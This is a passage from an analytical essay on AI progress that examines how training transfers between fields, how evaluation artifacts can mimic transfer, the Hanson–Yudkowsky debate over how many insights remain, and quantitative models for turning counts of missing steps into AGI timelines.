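Qwen's instruction-following score fell by 6.6 points here, whereas Huan and colleagues found a slight rise for the same starting model. An experiment on one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same training will affect another.

Some evidence still favours RL. Zhang and colleagues compared RL and SFT when each model could solve about 70% of the original 64 problems. Success on the most distant problems rose from 22% to 34% after RL and fell to 20% after SFT. With so few training problems, though, SFT was at the disadvantage that Hou and colleagues describe. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested models trained to use software tools in a new domain, where the RL model kept 96% of its accuracy and the SFT model kept 72%. RL probably transfers better under typical conditions, but the gap is smaller and less reliable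 than it looked in 2025. Later evidence has supported the difference between fields more consistently than the difference between training methods.

### What can look like transfer

Pre-training makes mathematics an unreliable test of transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite work in which rewards unrelated to the right answer still improved mathematics scores, especially in Qwen models. Such rewards can't have taught the models any mathematics, so they must have brought out ability the models already had from pre-training. Experimenters can check for this by training another copy of the model with random rewards. If its score on a test far from the training field rises as much as the other copies' scores, the training field didn't cause the gain.

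Answer formats cause a similar problem. A test program may look for the final answer in a particular place and give no credit to an untrained model that puts it elsewhere. In the table from Yang and colleagues, mathematics training raised a model's score on GPQA, the science test, from 10.7% to 19.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Since the model still scored below that after training, the gain suggests that it had learned something about how to answer and perhaps no science at all.

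The same thing may have happened in Hou and colleagues' experiment. RL on mathematics raised their model's score on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, from 9.2% to 45.7%. That increase accounts for about 3 of the 10 points the model gained on average across twelve general tests. Answer formats can also exaggerate losses. After SFT, both models that Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested scored exactly 0 on HaluEval, which asks yes-or-no questions. A model that knew nothing could get about half right by guessing, so these models had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read.

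Some experimenters try to separate transfer from learning the answer format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a model trained to find counterexamples to false theorems went from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, and attributes part of the gain to format because the original model often ignored the answer template. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught the template, raised the score to 55%. Reinforcement learning then added 10 points, which are better evidence of transfer. A simpler precaution is to teach every copy of the model the format on trivial problems before measuring its starting score.

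Finally, a test of transfer to a distant task may use one that closely resembles the training task. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models in six social settings and tested each model in all of them. The largest transfer, from 0.174 to 0.491, was between two settings that both involve haggling over a price. Someone who read only that the model had improved in an unseen environment could easily overestimate how broad the improvement was.

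Training on a similar-looking task can also help less than training on a different-looking one. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models on household chores or on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, and tested them in a simulated science laboratory. The laboratory tasks involve handling objects much as the chores do, but Sokoban was the better preparation. Across the four environments studied, transfer depended more on how much information the model had to sort through and how far ahead it had to plan than on how similar the tasks looked. Adding irrelevant details to the training environments also improved transfer, which supports the idea that the amount of information matters.

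### Methods that move between fields

To test whether a method transfers, researchers would apply it in each new field and compare it with the best earlier method there, giving both methods the same data, compute and tuning effort. This would measure the efficiency gain separately for each field.

The Transformer's inventors tested it on translation and on working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. By about 2019, it was the standard design for most language tasks. In 2020, Google researchers applied it to images by cutting each picture into small patches and treating the patches like words. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks, an older design that looks for local patterns, when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on up to 300 million. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller experiment might have concluded that the Transformer's advantage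 didn't carry over to images.

Attention needed more adaptation in other fields. In 2020, another Google team improved speech recognition by combining attention with convolution. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, uses attention in a network that its designers built around the geometry of molecules and the evolutionary history of proteins. Attention transferred in both cases, but specialists still had to work out how to use it. If every field needs years of such work, a broad method will produce gains one field at a time.

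Adoption is also weaker evidence than a direct comparison. Researchers may choose a Transformer because the software is mature, the chips suit it and their colleagues use it. In 2022 a team from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley updated a convolutional network with modern training methods and design choices, and it matched comparable Transformers on standard image tests. Part of the Transformer's apparent advantage in vision had come from the newer techniques used with it.

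For a measure that covers many inventions at once, economists turn to patents. A patent cites earlier patents that it builds on, so the citations an invention receives show where others have used it. The generality index is

G = 1 − Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of the invention's citations that come from field i. Suppose an invention receives 40% of its citations from chemistry, 30% from medicine, 20% from computing and 10% from transport. Its index is 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 0.70. One with 90% from computing and 10% from medicine scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18. If all citations come from one field the index is 0, and the maximum for four fields is 0.75.

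The result depends on how finely one divides the fields. If the chemistry citations in the first example come equally from two branches that count as separate fields, the index rises to 0.78 even though the invention is the same. Inventions with few citations also score too low. An invention that is equally useful in four fields should score 0.75, but with only two citations its expected score is 0.375, because two citations can come from at most two fields.

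*Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) applied the index to AI patents from 1990 to 2019, using several definitions of an AI patent. Patents identified by keywords scored highest and those from a US patent office classification scored lowest, but all the AI categories scored below patents in general. This is surprising for a technology often described as general-purpose. The data end before most of the Transformer's spread, and many important AI methods appear in research papers instead of patents. The index also leaves out citations from an invention's own class, so it shows how evenly use outside that class is spread rather than how much there is.

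Even a perfect citation record would show only that people had used a method. They may have chosen it because it was fashionable, or had to change it a great deal. Citations have other uses, such as the economist Robin Hanson's test of how unevenly progress is spread across discoveries, but they can't replace a comparison of performance.

### General problem-solving or task-by-task coverage

The mixed results may mean that models are acquiring general ways of solving problems. Ren and colleagues found support for this when they trained a model only on worked solutions to Countdown, a toy game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. The model's science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%. Countdown involves no science, so the model had probably learned habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. Its scores were well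 above chance before the training, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from learning the answer format.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared a model's solutions before and after RL on mathematics problems alone. On one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's attempts compared every pair of items. After the training, 11 of 16 attempts used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves a sorted list. But across all the questions they examined, the trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. Training seems to have changed which strategies the model tends to use, which helps on new tasks that suit those strategies and hurts on others.

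The other interpretation is that AI companies are improving their models one task at a time. Logic, puzzles and tables needed their own training data, and the models that Xi and colleagues trained gained little in unfamiliar environments. Companies' heavy spending on practice environments also fits this interpretation, although a company might still pay for the last 10% of the possible gain if its model already got 90% through transfer.

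Cost partly limits how far task-by-task coverage can go. The mixed training by Cheng, Hao and colleagues worked well with 3,000 problems per field, and at that rate 1,000 fields would need 3 million problems. Writing that many may be affordable, but scoring the answers reliably is harder, particularly in fields where experts disagree or where it takes years to learn whether a decision was right.

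The two readings imply different results for larger models. If general problem-solving is developing, transfer should increase as models become more capable, and each new field should need less data of its own. Ren and colleagues found a hint of this with Countdown, which added 8.9 points in science for a 14-billion-weight model but only 1.9 for an 8-billion-weight model. But Cheng, Hao and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern of transfer at 7 billion and 32 billion weights. These models are all far smaller than the leading commercial ones. An AI company could run a much better test by leaving one field out of its next round of post-training and reporting how much the model's score in that field rose.

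## How many steps forecasters think remain

If training on one kind of task made models better at nearly everything, general capability might need few further advances. The transfer experiments don't settle whether it does, and forecasters' estimates of the number of remaining steps range from zero to thousands. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for early warnings about the dangers of AI, have been arguing about this since the 1990s.

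### Many small tools or a few deep insights

Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity* (1998), a mailing-list post, answers an objection from Hanson. Hanson argued that if most AI progress came from half a dozen big insights, those insights would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that is far from true, he concluded that many small insights must matter too. Yudkowsky replied that two sentences can state the essential insight of general relativity, yet understanding them takes years. He was counting only the ideas that the rest depends on, while Hanson included everything a practitioner has to learn.

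Yudkowsky and Hanson argued again at length between 2008 and 2013. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, collects the numbers each gave. Yudkowsky thought that "about ten" insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He also expected some large insights, but very few compared with the small ones.

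Hanson bases his estimate on the history of technology. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argues that most of the value in tools lies in fairly specific ones, and he sees no reason for intelligence to be different. Locomotives improved over many decades, and the biggest jumps accounted for a small fraction of the total improvement. Large ideas also need many small ones to make them work, which makes their effect more gradual. He also says that people who see an impressive demonstration tend to underestimate the range of tasks that remain. In the 1960s, for example, some thought that a machine able to play chess could do anything.

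Humans can do far more than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky attributes much of the difference to a better brain design, while Hanson attributes it to culture, which let humans accumulate knowledge over generations. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) adds the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. It was simpler than the original AlphaGo, with one network instead of two, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. It played better than the original without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, the need for such accumulated knowledge should have prevented gains this rapid.

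Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero is a narrow tool, and that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve quickly without much human knowledge. He also argued that just as one large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often large earthquakes happen, one large AI advance shouldn't much change estimates of how AI progresses, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

The earthquake comparison works only if the frequency is already well known. Suppose a jump of this size had a 60% chance of happening in a given decade on Yudkowsky's view and a 20% chance on Hanson's. One jump would triple the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, and two independent jumps would multiply them by nine. To say that one jump means little, Hanson has to hold that it was almost as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's. He more or less does, since he told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was in line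 with the previous 70 years of computer innovation.

Later systems partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games, and language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Both fit Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But Hanson also thought well of Cyc, a database of facts that its builders wrote by hand, and Yudkowsky was right to dismiss it. Yudkowsky has since said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued such systems would be. The review found no clear prediction of this in the original debate.

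The review gives Hanson a slight overall lead, largely because progress has needed so much computing power, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's. The review also leans towards Hanson on the number of insights, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. Someone else could describe the same change as much more compute plus one or two ideas. The review credits Hanson, too, with expecting AI teams to benefit from one another's work, since an improvement to the Transformer helps with speech, text and images. But that wide usefulness fits poorly with his claim that intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general.

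### Are citations in machine learning unusually concentrated?

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citation data to test part of the dispute. Larger advances generally attract more citations, so if machine learning progresses in unusually large lumps, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. He expected citations in recent machine learning to be about as concentrated as in other fields.

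Comparing fields fairly requires an adjustment, because some cite far more than others. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 60 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 3, and so does a paper with 15 in a field that averages 5. They found that the adjusted scores followed almost the same curve in all 14 fields they examined. The curve is roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the scores form a bell curve. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) puts the standard deviation of those logarithms, σ, between 1 and 1.2. For a lognormal curve, the top tenth of papers receive this share of all citations:

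share = Φ(σ − 1.28)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is 39% when σ is 1 and 47% when σ is 1.2, so a field with typical concentration should have a share close to that range.

The baseline is less uniform than Hanson assumed. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked 184 fields. If the curve were universal, about 10% of each field's papers should rank among the most cited tenth overall, after the adjustment. In 55 fields the share was below 9% or above 11%, while chance would produce about 13 such fields. Excluding uncited papers reduced this to 23 of 176 fields, against 14 expected by chance. Fields also differed much more when Waltman and colleagues counted citations over three years instead of ten. This is a problem for Hanson's test, because he suggested that even five years of recent machine learning should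 reveal a difference.

The closest older data cover computer science as a whole. Franceschet (2009), in *The skewness of computer science*, counted citations to papers from 1999 using the Gini index, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper has them all. It was 0.73 for journal papers and 0.88 for conference papers, and one conference paper alone had 7% of all the conference citations. Much of this concentration comes from papers that nobody cited, which made up 21% of the journal papers and 56% of the conference papers. If u is the uncited share, the Gini index among cited papers is

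G_cited = (G − u) / (1 − u)

This gives a Gini index of about 0.66 for journals and 0.73 for conferences. A lognormal curve with σ between 1 and 1.2 has an index of 0.52 to 0.60, so computer science looks more concentrated than the standard curve. But Franceschet pooled subfields with different average citation counts, which raises the index even if each subfield follows the standard curve.

In machine learning, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the five most-cited papers dominate citations, as they do in computer vision. Citations in web search and information retrieval are more evenly spread. It counts more than 20,000 citations for the paper that introduced the Transformer. But these are raw counts, and machine learning has grown so much that its top papers would have more citations than those of other subfields even if citations were distributed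 the same way in each. The evidence is weakly against Hanson's expectation, but none of these studies includes the test he described.

Even a well-run test could mislead, because citations depend on more than the size of an advance. Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, examined 17,942 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and linked differences in citations to the authors' positions in networks of collaborators. Machine learning also relies heavily on preprints, which authors post online before any journal accepts them, and *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) found that citations are more unequal among preprints than among journal papers. Kim, Adolph and colleagues showed a bias in the other direction, in which the Gini index and similar measures of inequality fall as the number of papers and citations rises, even when nothing else has changed.

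Hanson himself later raised the more basic objection that citations might follow the rank of an advance rather than its size. Suppose one field has three advances worth 100, 10 and 1, and another has three worth 3, 2 and 1. If researchers in both fields give most of their citations to the best paper and far fewer to the next, the two fields will have identical citation curves, although progress in the first is much lumpier. Hanson thought this unlikely, but it would explain why the citation curves of so many fields look the same.

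A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. It combined many small improvements that had no effect on the yield individually but together raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Citations to those improvements could have been spread quite evenly. AI could likewise gain a new ability suddenly when the last of many small parts is in place, even if citations are evenly spread. Companies also now keep many of their advances secret, which leaves nothing to cite.

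### Later counts, from one to many

Recent forecasters usually count missing abilities or breakthroughs instead of every insight. Epsilla's *DeepMind CEO Speaks Out* (2026), a company blog post from May, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks present methods, including pre-training and step-by-step reasoning, will remain part of AGI, but one or two critical things are still missing. Other forecasters have guessed that fewer than ten significant insights remain, partly because past breakthroughs were simple to implement once someone had thought of them.

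In a podcast with his colleague Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett, who had shorter timelines than Erdil, observed that AI had mastered complex games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the middle of the decade. If only three or four such domains remained, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that the number is probably higher.

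Erdil objected that training compute had grown by about nine orders of magnitude (a billionfold) while AI mastered those three domains, and that it can't keep growing like that. Tamay Besiroglu, who later founded a company with Erdil to automate work, gave the arithmetic in a 2025 interview that Dwarkesh Patel conducted with both men. One large ability arrived for roughly every three orders of magnitude of compute growth. Perhaps three or four orders remain before the cost takes up a sizable share of world output, which would yield about one more ability. Besiroglu suggested three that might still be missing: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and fully understanding images and sound as well as text. At the same rate, those would need about nine more orders of magnitude.

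This calculation treats compute as the cause of each new ability, which is doubtful. Patel pointed out that reasoning training had used only a small fraction of a model's total compute. Besiroglu replied that reasoning seems to require few resources only in hindsight. Building a reasoning model in 2015 would have required tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of training text and much more efficient ways of running the model, and solving those problems took years.

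Erdil expects a long list mainly because earlier short lists turned out to be incomplete. In 2010, a forecaster could also have said that one or two things were left. People once thought that a machine with certain abilities would transform the economy, but when AI acquired them, weaknesses that nobody had paid much attention to became the obstacle. For example, models got much better at common-sense questions about what happens when someone moves an object, but the economy hardly changed.

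Erdil illustrates this kind of weakness with a puzzle. A model can look in any of ten files, one of which contains a password. Each look costs $1 and the password is worth $3. Finding it takes 5.5 looks on average, so a player who searches until they find it loses an average of $2.50, and the best choice is not to play. Models in early 2025 usually started opening files anyway. He expected developers to fix failures on individual puzzles like this one, but he also expected models to fail on new puzzles that were just as simple.

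Erdil also argues that the abilities people find ordinary may be the hardest to reproduce. Computers needed about five orders of magnitude of compute and software progress to go from middling chess player to world champion. Human brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use, so evolution can't have optimised people for chess. Almost everyone can handle objects or adapt a plan when something goes wrong, which suggests that evolution optimised those abilities over a long time and that they may be difficult for AI. He admits that the pattern has exceptions.

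Barnett answered that models keep passing tests that critics had thought would stop them, and that AI's small economic effect so far doesn't prove it lacks many abilities. Most jobs need several abilities at once, so the last one to arrive could release the value of all the others. Erdil agreed that nobody could simply extrapolate from the economic effect. On the podcast, he put AI that can do any remote job about 30 years away, but his median in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) is about 20 years.

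### The view that no new step is necessary

Some people think larger training runs and ordinary improvements will be enough. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose argument Patel put to Erdil and Besiroglu, compares current models to small general intelligences held back by practical constraints. For instance, they have little training in using office software and know little about the job they are doing. Removing such constraints takes engineering work but perhaps no new ideas. Patel's example was ChatGPT, where about 1% more compute turned a text predictor into a competent conversational assistant.

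Besiroglu replied that someone could have said the same about AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also played chess and shogi. It looked like a small general intelligence that only needed text and context, but adding them would not have worked. Erdil added that the results were poor when researchers applied AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. Language models are a better starting point because they already handle many subjects, but people also overestimated AlphaZero at the time.

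Erdil estimates that a human brain uses roughly 10²⁴ FLOP to learn. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much, so current training methods must be far less efficient than the brain, which is another difficulty for scaling. More compute could still make up for this. Erdil gave a 20% to 25% chance that models would match the brain by about 2030 if compute is the main thing that matters, and about 15% after allowing for the possibility that it isn't.

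*Where do we go from here*, an audience member's notes on one of Hassabis's talks, reports that he is unsure whether larger scale or new designs will be enough, so DeepMind is pursuing both. Progress in 2026 fits ordinary improvement better than pure scaling, since several Claude models advanced the frontier with less training compute than Grok 4. But this doesn't show that ordinary improvement will produce every remaining ability.

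### Which abilities are still missing in late 2026?

Lists of missing abilities go out of date quickly, so each entry needs a date. In *DeepMind's CEO Says AGI May Be ~4 Years Away*, Wu reports that on 29 April 2026 Hassabis named continual learning, long reasoning and memory as missing. An undated summary, *DeepMind's CEO said there are still 3 areas where AGI systems can't*, gives his list as continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. Other lists include data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples.

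Continual learning, which appears on nearly every list, means learning from experience after training ends. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, though the model can still keep notes and read them later. The transfer experiments give some reason to think that more training alone won't solve the problem. The small model that Yang and colleagues trained on science got worse at science when they then trained it on mathematics. Most benchmarks can't detect improvement in continual learning because the model starts each task afresh.

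AI's ability to act independently on a computer has improved faster than Erdil expected. In 2025 he guessed that it would probably not be the next major ability to arrive, and Barnett described OpenAI's agent getting stuck in loops on ordinary web pages. GPT-6 Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that computer use now works much of the time. METR's time horizons also provide something like the clear trend Erdil wanted to see, although only for software. Progress on planning over months or years is less certain. The models in Hong's trial of November 2026 fell short of an employee's standard even on shorter tasks, and their tendency to settle for the first attempt would do more harm in a longer project.

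Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if a model could finish an arbitrary, newly released video game. ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games with unexplained rules, tests a simpler version of this ability. Astra came close to a perfect score with an adapter for its provider's system but did much worse with the standard harness. That is a lot of progress on learning unfamiliar rules, but a commercial game can take a person dozens of hours to finish. The gap between the two scores is also relevant to consistency, because the result still depended heavily on how the model was connected to the test.

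A model's data efficiency depends on whether one measures it during pre-training or afterwards. Pre-training still takes trillions of words, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. But a trained model can learn quite a lot from a few examples, as the small model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did. It is unclear whether heavy use of data in pre-training prevents general capability, since a developer can pre-train a model once and then copy it. The need for so much data matters more for skills with hardly any written record.

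Reasoning is one entry that forecasters should now cross off or define much more narrowly. Erdil says he had expected models to take about twice as long as they did to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By September 2026, Astra had nearly saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

### Why the counts don't compare

Forecasters who agree about the future can still count different numbers of remaining steps, because a step has no natural unit. The Transformer, which accounts for a large share of measured efficiency gains, is usually counted as one step. But it combined attention, which researchers had already used for translation, with shortcut connections between layers, a method of marking word order, and a way to keep the network's internal numbers stable. Training it well also required fast chips, good software, and the Adam procedure for adjusting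 weights. A historian could reasonably count a dozen steps. Hanson's thousands and Yudkowsky's ten may therefore differ partly because the two forecasters divide progress into steps of different sizes.

The number of missing abilities can also differ from the number of advances needed to supply them. Barnett counted language and mathematical reasoning as separate domains, yet the same network design serves both. Conversely, continual learning might require two advances, one that lets a model update its weights without forgetting and another that helps it decide which experiences to learn from. Suppose a forecaster lists five missing abilities. If one advance will supply three of them, the fourth needs two advances, and the fifth will come with larger training runs, then the five abilities require three advances.

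Wu and Epsilla, who seem to be describing the same interview, report that Hassabis sees three missing abilities and one or two missing breakthroughs. Both counts can be right, because a model that kept learning from experience would also have a better memory and might reason better over long periods. Someone who treated each ability as a separate step would probably count too many.

### Making a count that others can check

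*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a critical forum post, suggests dividing AGI into research problems and asking people to forecast each one. To make such a list usable, a forecaster can write down four things for every entry: the ability, a test that would show it, the evidence that present methods fail, and any other entries it depends on. Three of the abilities above might look like this:

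| Ability | Test | Evidence that present methods fail | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | After a month in a job, the model does better than a fresh copy with the same notes | Hassabis's statement of April 2026; forgetting in small models | Nothing else listed |
| Managing long projects | The model finishes a three-month project to an employee's standard | No model met the standard on shorter tasks in November 2026 | Possibly continual learning |
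| Mastering unfamiliar environments | The model finishes a new commercial game in about the time a person needs | Weak, since scores on small games are already high | Possibly nothing |

Requiring evidence for each entry, in the evidence column, removes those listed only out of habit. An entry also needs a reason to think that present methods will keep failing, because if a score is low but rises with every new model, a new step may not be needed. The last column shows where one advance might cover two rows.

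The forecaster can then give each row a probability that it needs a new advance, instead of just counting the rows. With invented probabilities of 70%, 40% and 20%, the expected number of rows that need one is 1.3. If the rows are independent, the chance that none of them does, and that scaling and ordinary improvements are enough, is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%. If long projects fail only because models can't learn as they go, the first two rows describe the same problem, and that chance rises to 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%.

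Erdil's objection that the lists are incomplete is a reason to add one more row, for abilities that nobody has yet noticed are missing. A forecaster can estimate its size by counting the obstacles that people later added to lists from several years ago. A forecaster who leaves the row out is assuming that today's list is complete.

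## Turning step counts and efficiency trends into dates

A list of missing steps is not enough to predict a date. A simple model with invented rates shows how much the date depends on the pace of each step and whether the steps can overlap. Suppose a step has the same chance of success every year, no matter how long researchers have worked on it. If λ is that yearly rate, the step takes 1/λ years on average.

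### Steps in sequence and steps in parallel

If each of k steps has to wait for the one before it, the average total time is

k / λ

If researchers can work on all k steps from the start, the average total time is

H_k / λ, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

The second formula adds up the average wait for each success. With ten steps under way, the first success comes in a tenth of the time a single step takes. Nine steps then remain, so the next success takes a ninth of the single-step time, and so on until the last step, which takes the full 1/λ.

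If each step takes three years on average, ten steps take an average of 30 years in sequence and 3 × 2.93, or about 8.8 years, in parallel. The chance of an early finish differs even more. In parallel, each step has a 1 − e⁻², or 86%, chance of success within six years, so the chance that all ten succeed in that time is 0.865¹⁰, or 23%. In sequence, the chance is about 1 in 20,000, because six years is enough for only two steps on average.

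| Steps | Average time per step | Total in sequence | Total in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 broad steps | 8 years | 16 years | 12 years |
| 10 narrow steps | 1 year | 10 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 steps | 3 years | 30 years | 8.8 years |
| 20 steps | 3 years | 60 years | 10.8 years |
| 1,000 steps | 3 years | 3,000 years | 22 years |

In the table, ten fast, narrow steps take less time than two slow, broad ones whether the steps happen in sequence or in parallel, so forecasters can't get a date from the number of steps without also knowing the rate. A mistake in the count matters much more if the steps happen in sequence, because going from 10 steps to 20 then adds 30 years, compared with only two in parallel. Hanson's thousands of small insights could therefore arrive sooner than Yudkowsky's ten large ones if enough people worked on them at the same time.

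Working on steps in parallel saves time only if the field grows or if extra people would have been little use on a single step. If a fixed workforce divides itself equally among the unfinished steps, and a step with a tenth of the researchers takes ten times as long, then ten steps take 30 years on average, just as they would in sequence.

### A trend line through past insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, counted past discoveries that it considered at least as significant as the LSTM, instead of listing the steps still missing. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts, the group fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945 and assumed that the line would continue. Nobody knows how many insights general capability requires, so the model uses a probability distribution over the share already found. Users can enter their own distribution or choose a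 Pareto distribution, whose long tail allows for an enormous number of missing insights.

A simplified version shows what this implies. Let n be the number of insights so far and N the total needed, with a Pareto distribution for N:

P(N > x) = (n / x)^α

If the field took T years to collect n insights at a steady rate, it will have n(T + t)/T of them after another t years. The probability that these are enough is

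P = 1 − (T / (T + t))^α

The number of insights cancels out, so it makes no difference whether the list has 50 entries or 500, as long as its compilers applied the same standard throughout. This avoids the problem that steps have no natural unit, but the forecast then depends on little more than the age of the field. With α = 0.23 and a starting year of 2018, so that T is 73, the formula gives a 3% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 16% by 2100. Epoch AI lists 4%, 8% and 15% for the actual model, and a median later than the year 3000.

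The assumption that discoveries continue at a constant rate is the weakest part of the forecast. Epoch AI points out that it is too optimistic if researchers have already found the easiest insights, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. In the simplified version, halving the rate of discovery from 2018 lowers the probability for 2050 from 8% to about 4%. If the rate instead grows by 10% a year, the probability rises to about 27%.

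A list compiled in hindsight may also hide an acceleration in progress. It takes years to recognise that an insight was important, so the list probably misses recent ones. And the model counts every insight equally, whether it improved almost everything or only just met the standard for inclusion. Epoch AI's staff gave the model 3% of their total weight when they compared five model-based forecasts.

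### What decades without success imply

Tom Davidson used even less information in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI. He then works out what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI might arrive.

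In the simplest version, each year is a trial that can succeed or fail. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/X, the chance in the next year after n failures is 1/(X + n). Davidson's central value for X is 300, based on how often other ambitious research projects have succeeded. After 64 failures, the chance in the next year is 1/364, and the chance of success within the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

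One might expect this to fall a lot if AGI needs several separate steps. Davidson tested this by giving each step its own prior and multiplying the results, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25%. With two steps, each then needs a 50% chance within the century, which makes X about 101. The calculation goes as follows:

| | By end of 2020 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
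| Chance that one particular step is complete | 39% | 45% |
| Chance that both are complete | 15.3% | 19.8% |

Given that at least one step was missing in 2020, the chance of having both by 2036 is (19.8 − 15.3) / (100 − 15.3), or a little over 5%. Davidson's figures are 5.4% for two steps and 6.9% for 100. The probability rises with the number of steps because a project with many steps almost never succeeds in its first few decades, so more of the fixed 25% has to fall later, including in the years to 2036. Requiring the steps to come one after another shifts the probability in the same direction, but further.

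This result depends on two choices. Davidson holds the 100-year figure fixed because the low starting chance of 1/300 already allows for AGI being complicated. If each of the two steps were as hard as AGI was in the one-step version, the result would be 1.4%. Davidson also assumes only that something was missing in 2020, not how much. A forecaster who knew that exactly one of the two steps was missing would give AGI a 9% chance of arriving by 2036. If both were missing, the chance would be 9% of 9%, or 0.8%. The number of steps still missing can therefore change the forecast by a factor of ten, while the total number of steps hardly affects it.

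Davidson treats the steps as independent, so finishing one gives no information about the others. Broad advances make this unrealistic, because a single method may complete several steps or show that they are easier than they looked. Davidson says the model still improves on treating AGI as a single step, as long as at least two of the steps are roughly independent.

Counting trials by researcher-years or training compute raises the probability, because both have grown quickly. Davidson's overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. By design, the estimate leaves out what AI systems have learned to do, so a forecaster would start with it and then add that evidence.

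### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a much lower number in their 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Their subject is AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They name ten conditions for reaching it by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
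| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
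| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product of the probabilities is 0.4%. Only the first two conditions are directly about algorithms, and the chance of meeting both is 24%. The running-cost condition lowers the product most, and it also depends on algorithms, since a more efficient model needs fewer operations to do the same work.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but Yudkowsky argues that people rarely raise the later probabilities enough, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. To estimate the probability of the fifth condition, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first four have been met, and in that world AI progress has probably gone very well.

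An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy, with each of ten steps having a 90% chance of success, or hard, with each having a 25% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true would give each step a 57.5% chance. Multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%, the same as the essay's answer. But the true chance that all ten succeed is half of 0.9¹⁰, or about 17%. A forecaster who updated properly would raise the second step to 76% after the first succeeded, and the sixth to almost 90% after five successes.

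Breadth is one reason for steps to be linked this way. If a single learning method drives progress on many abilities, the steps that require them are likely to succeed or fail together. The objection is weaker for conditions such as war and pandemics, which have little to do with how hard AI is. The 0.4% estimate could still be right, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders state each probability as conditional on the earlier ones, but it is very sensitive to how well they imagined those conditions. Their ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%, and if it were 75%, the product would be nearly 6%.

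### Discounting progress in forecasts based on compute

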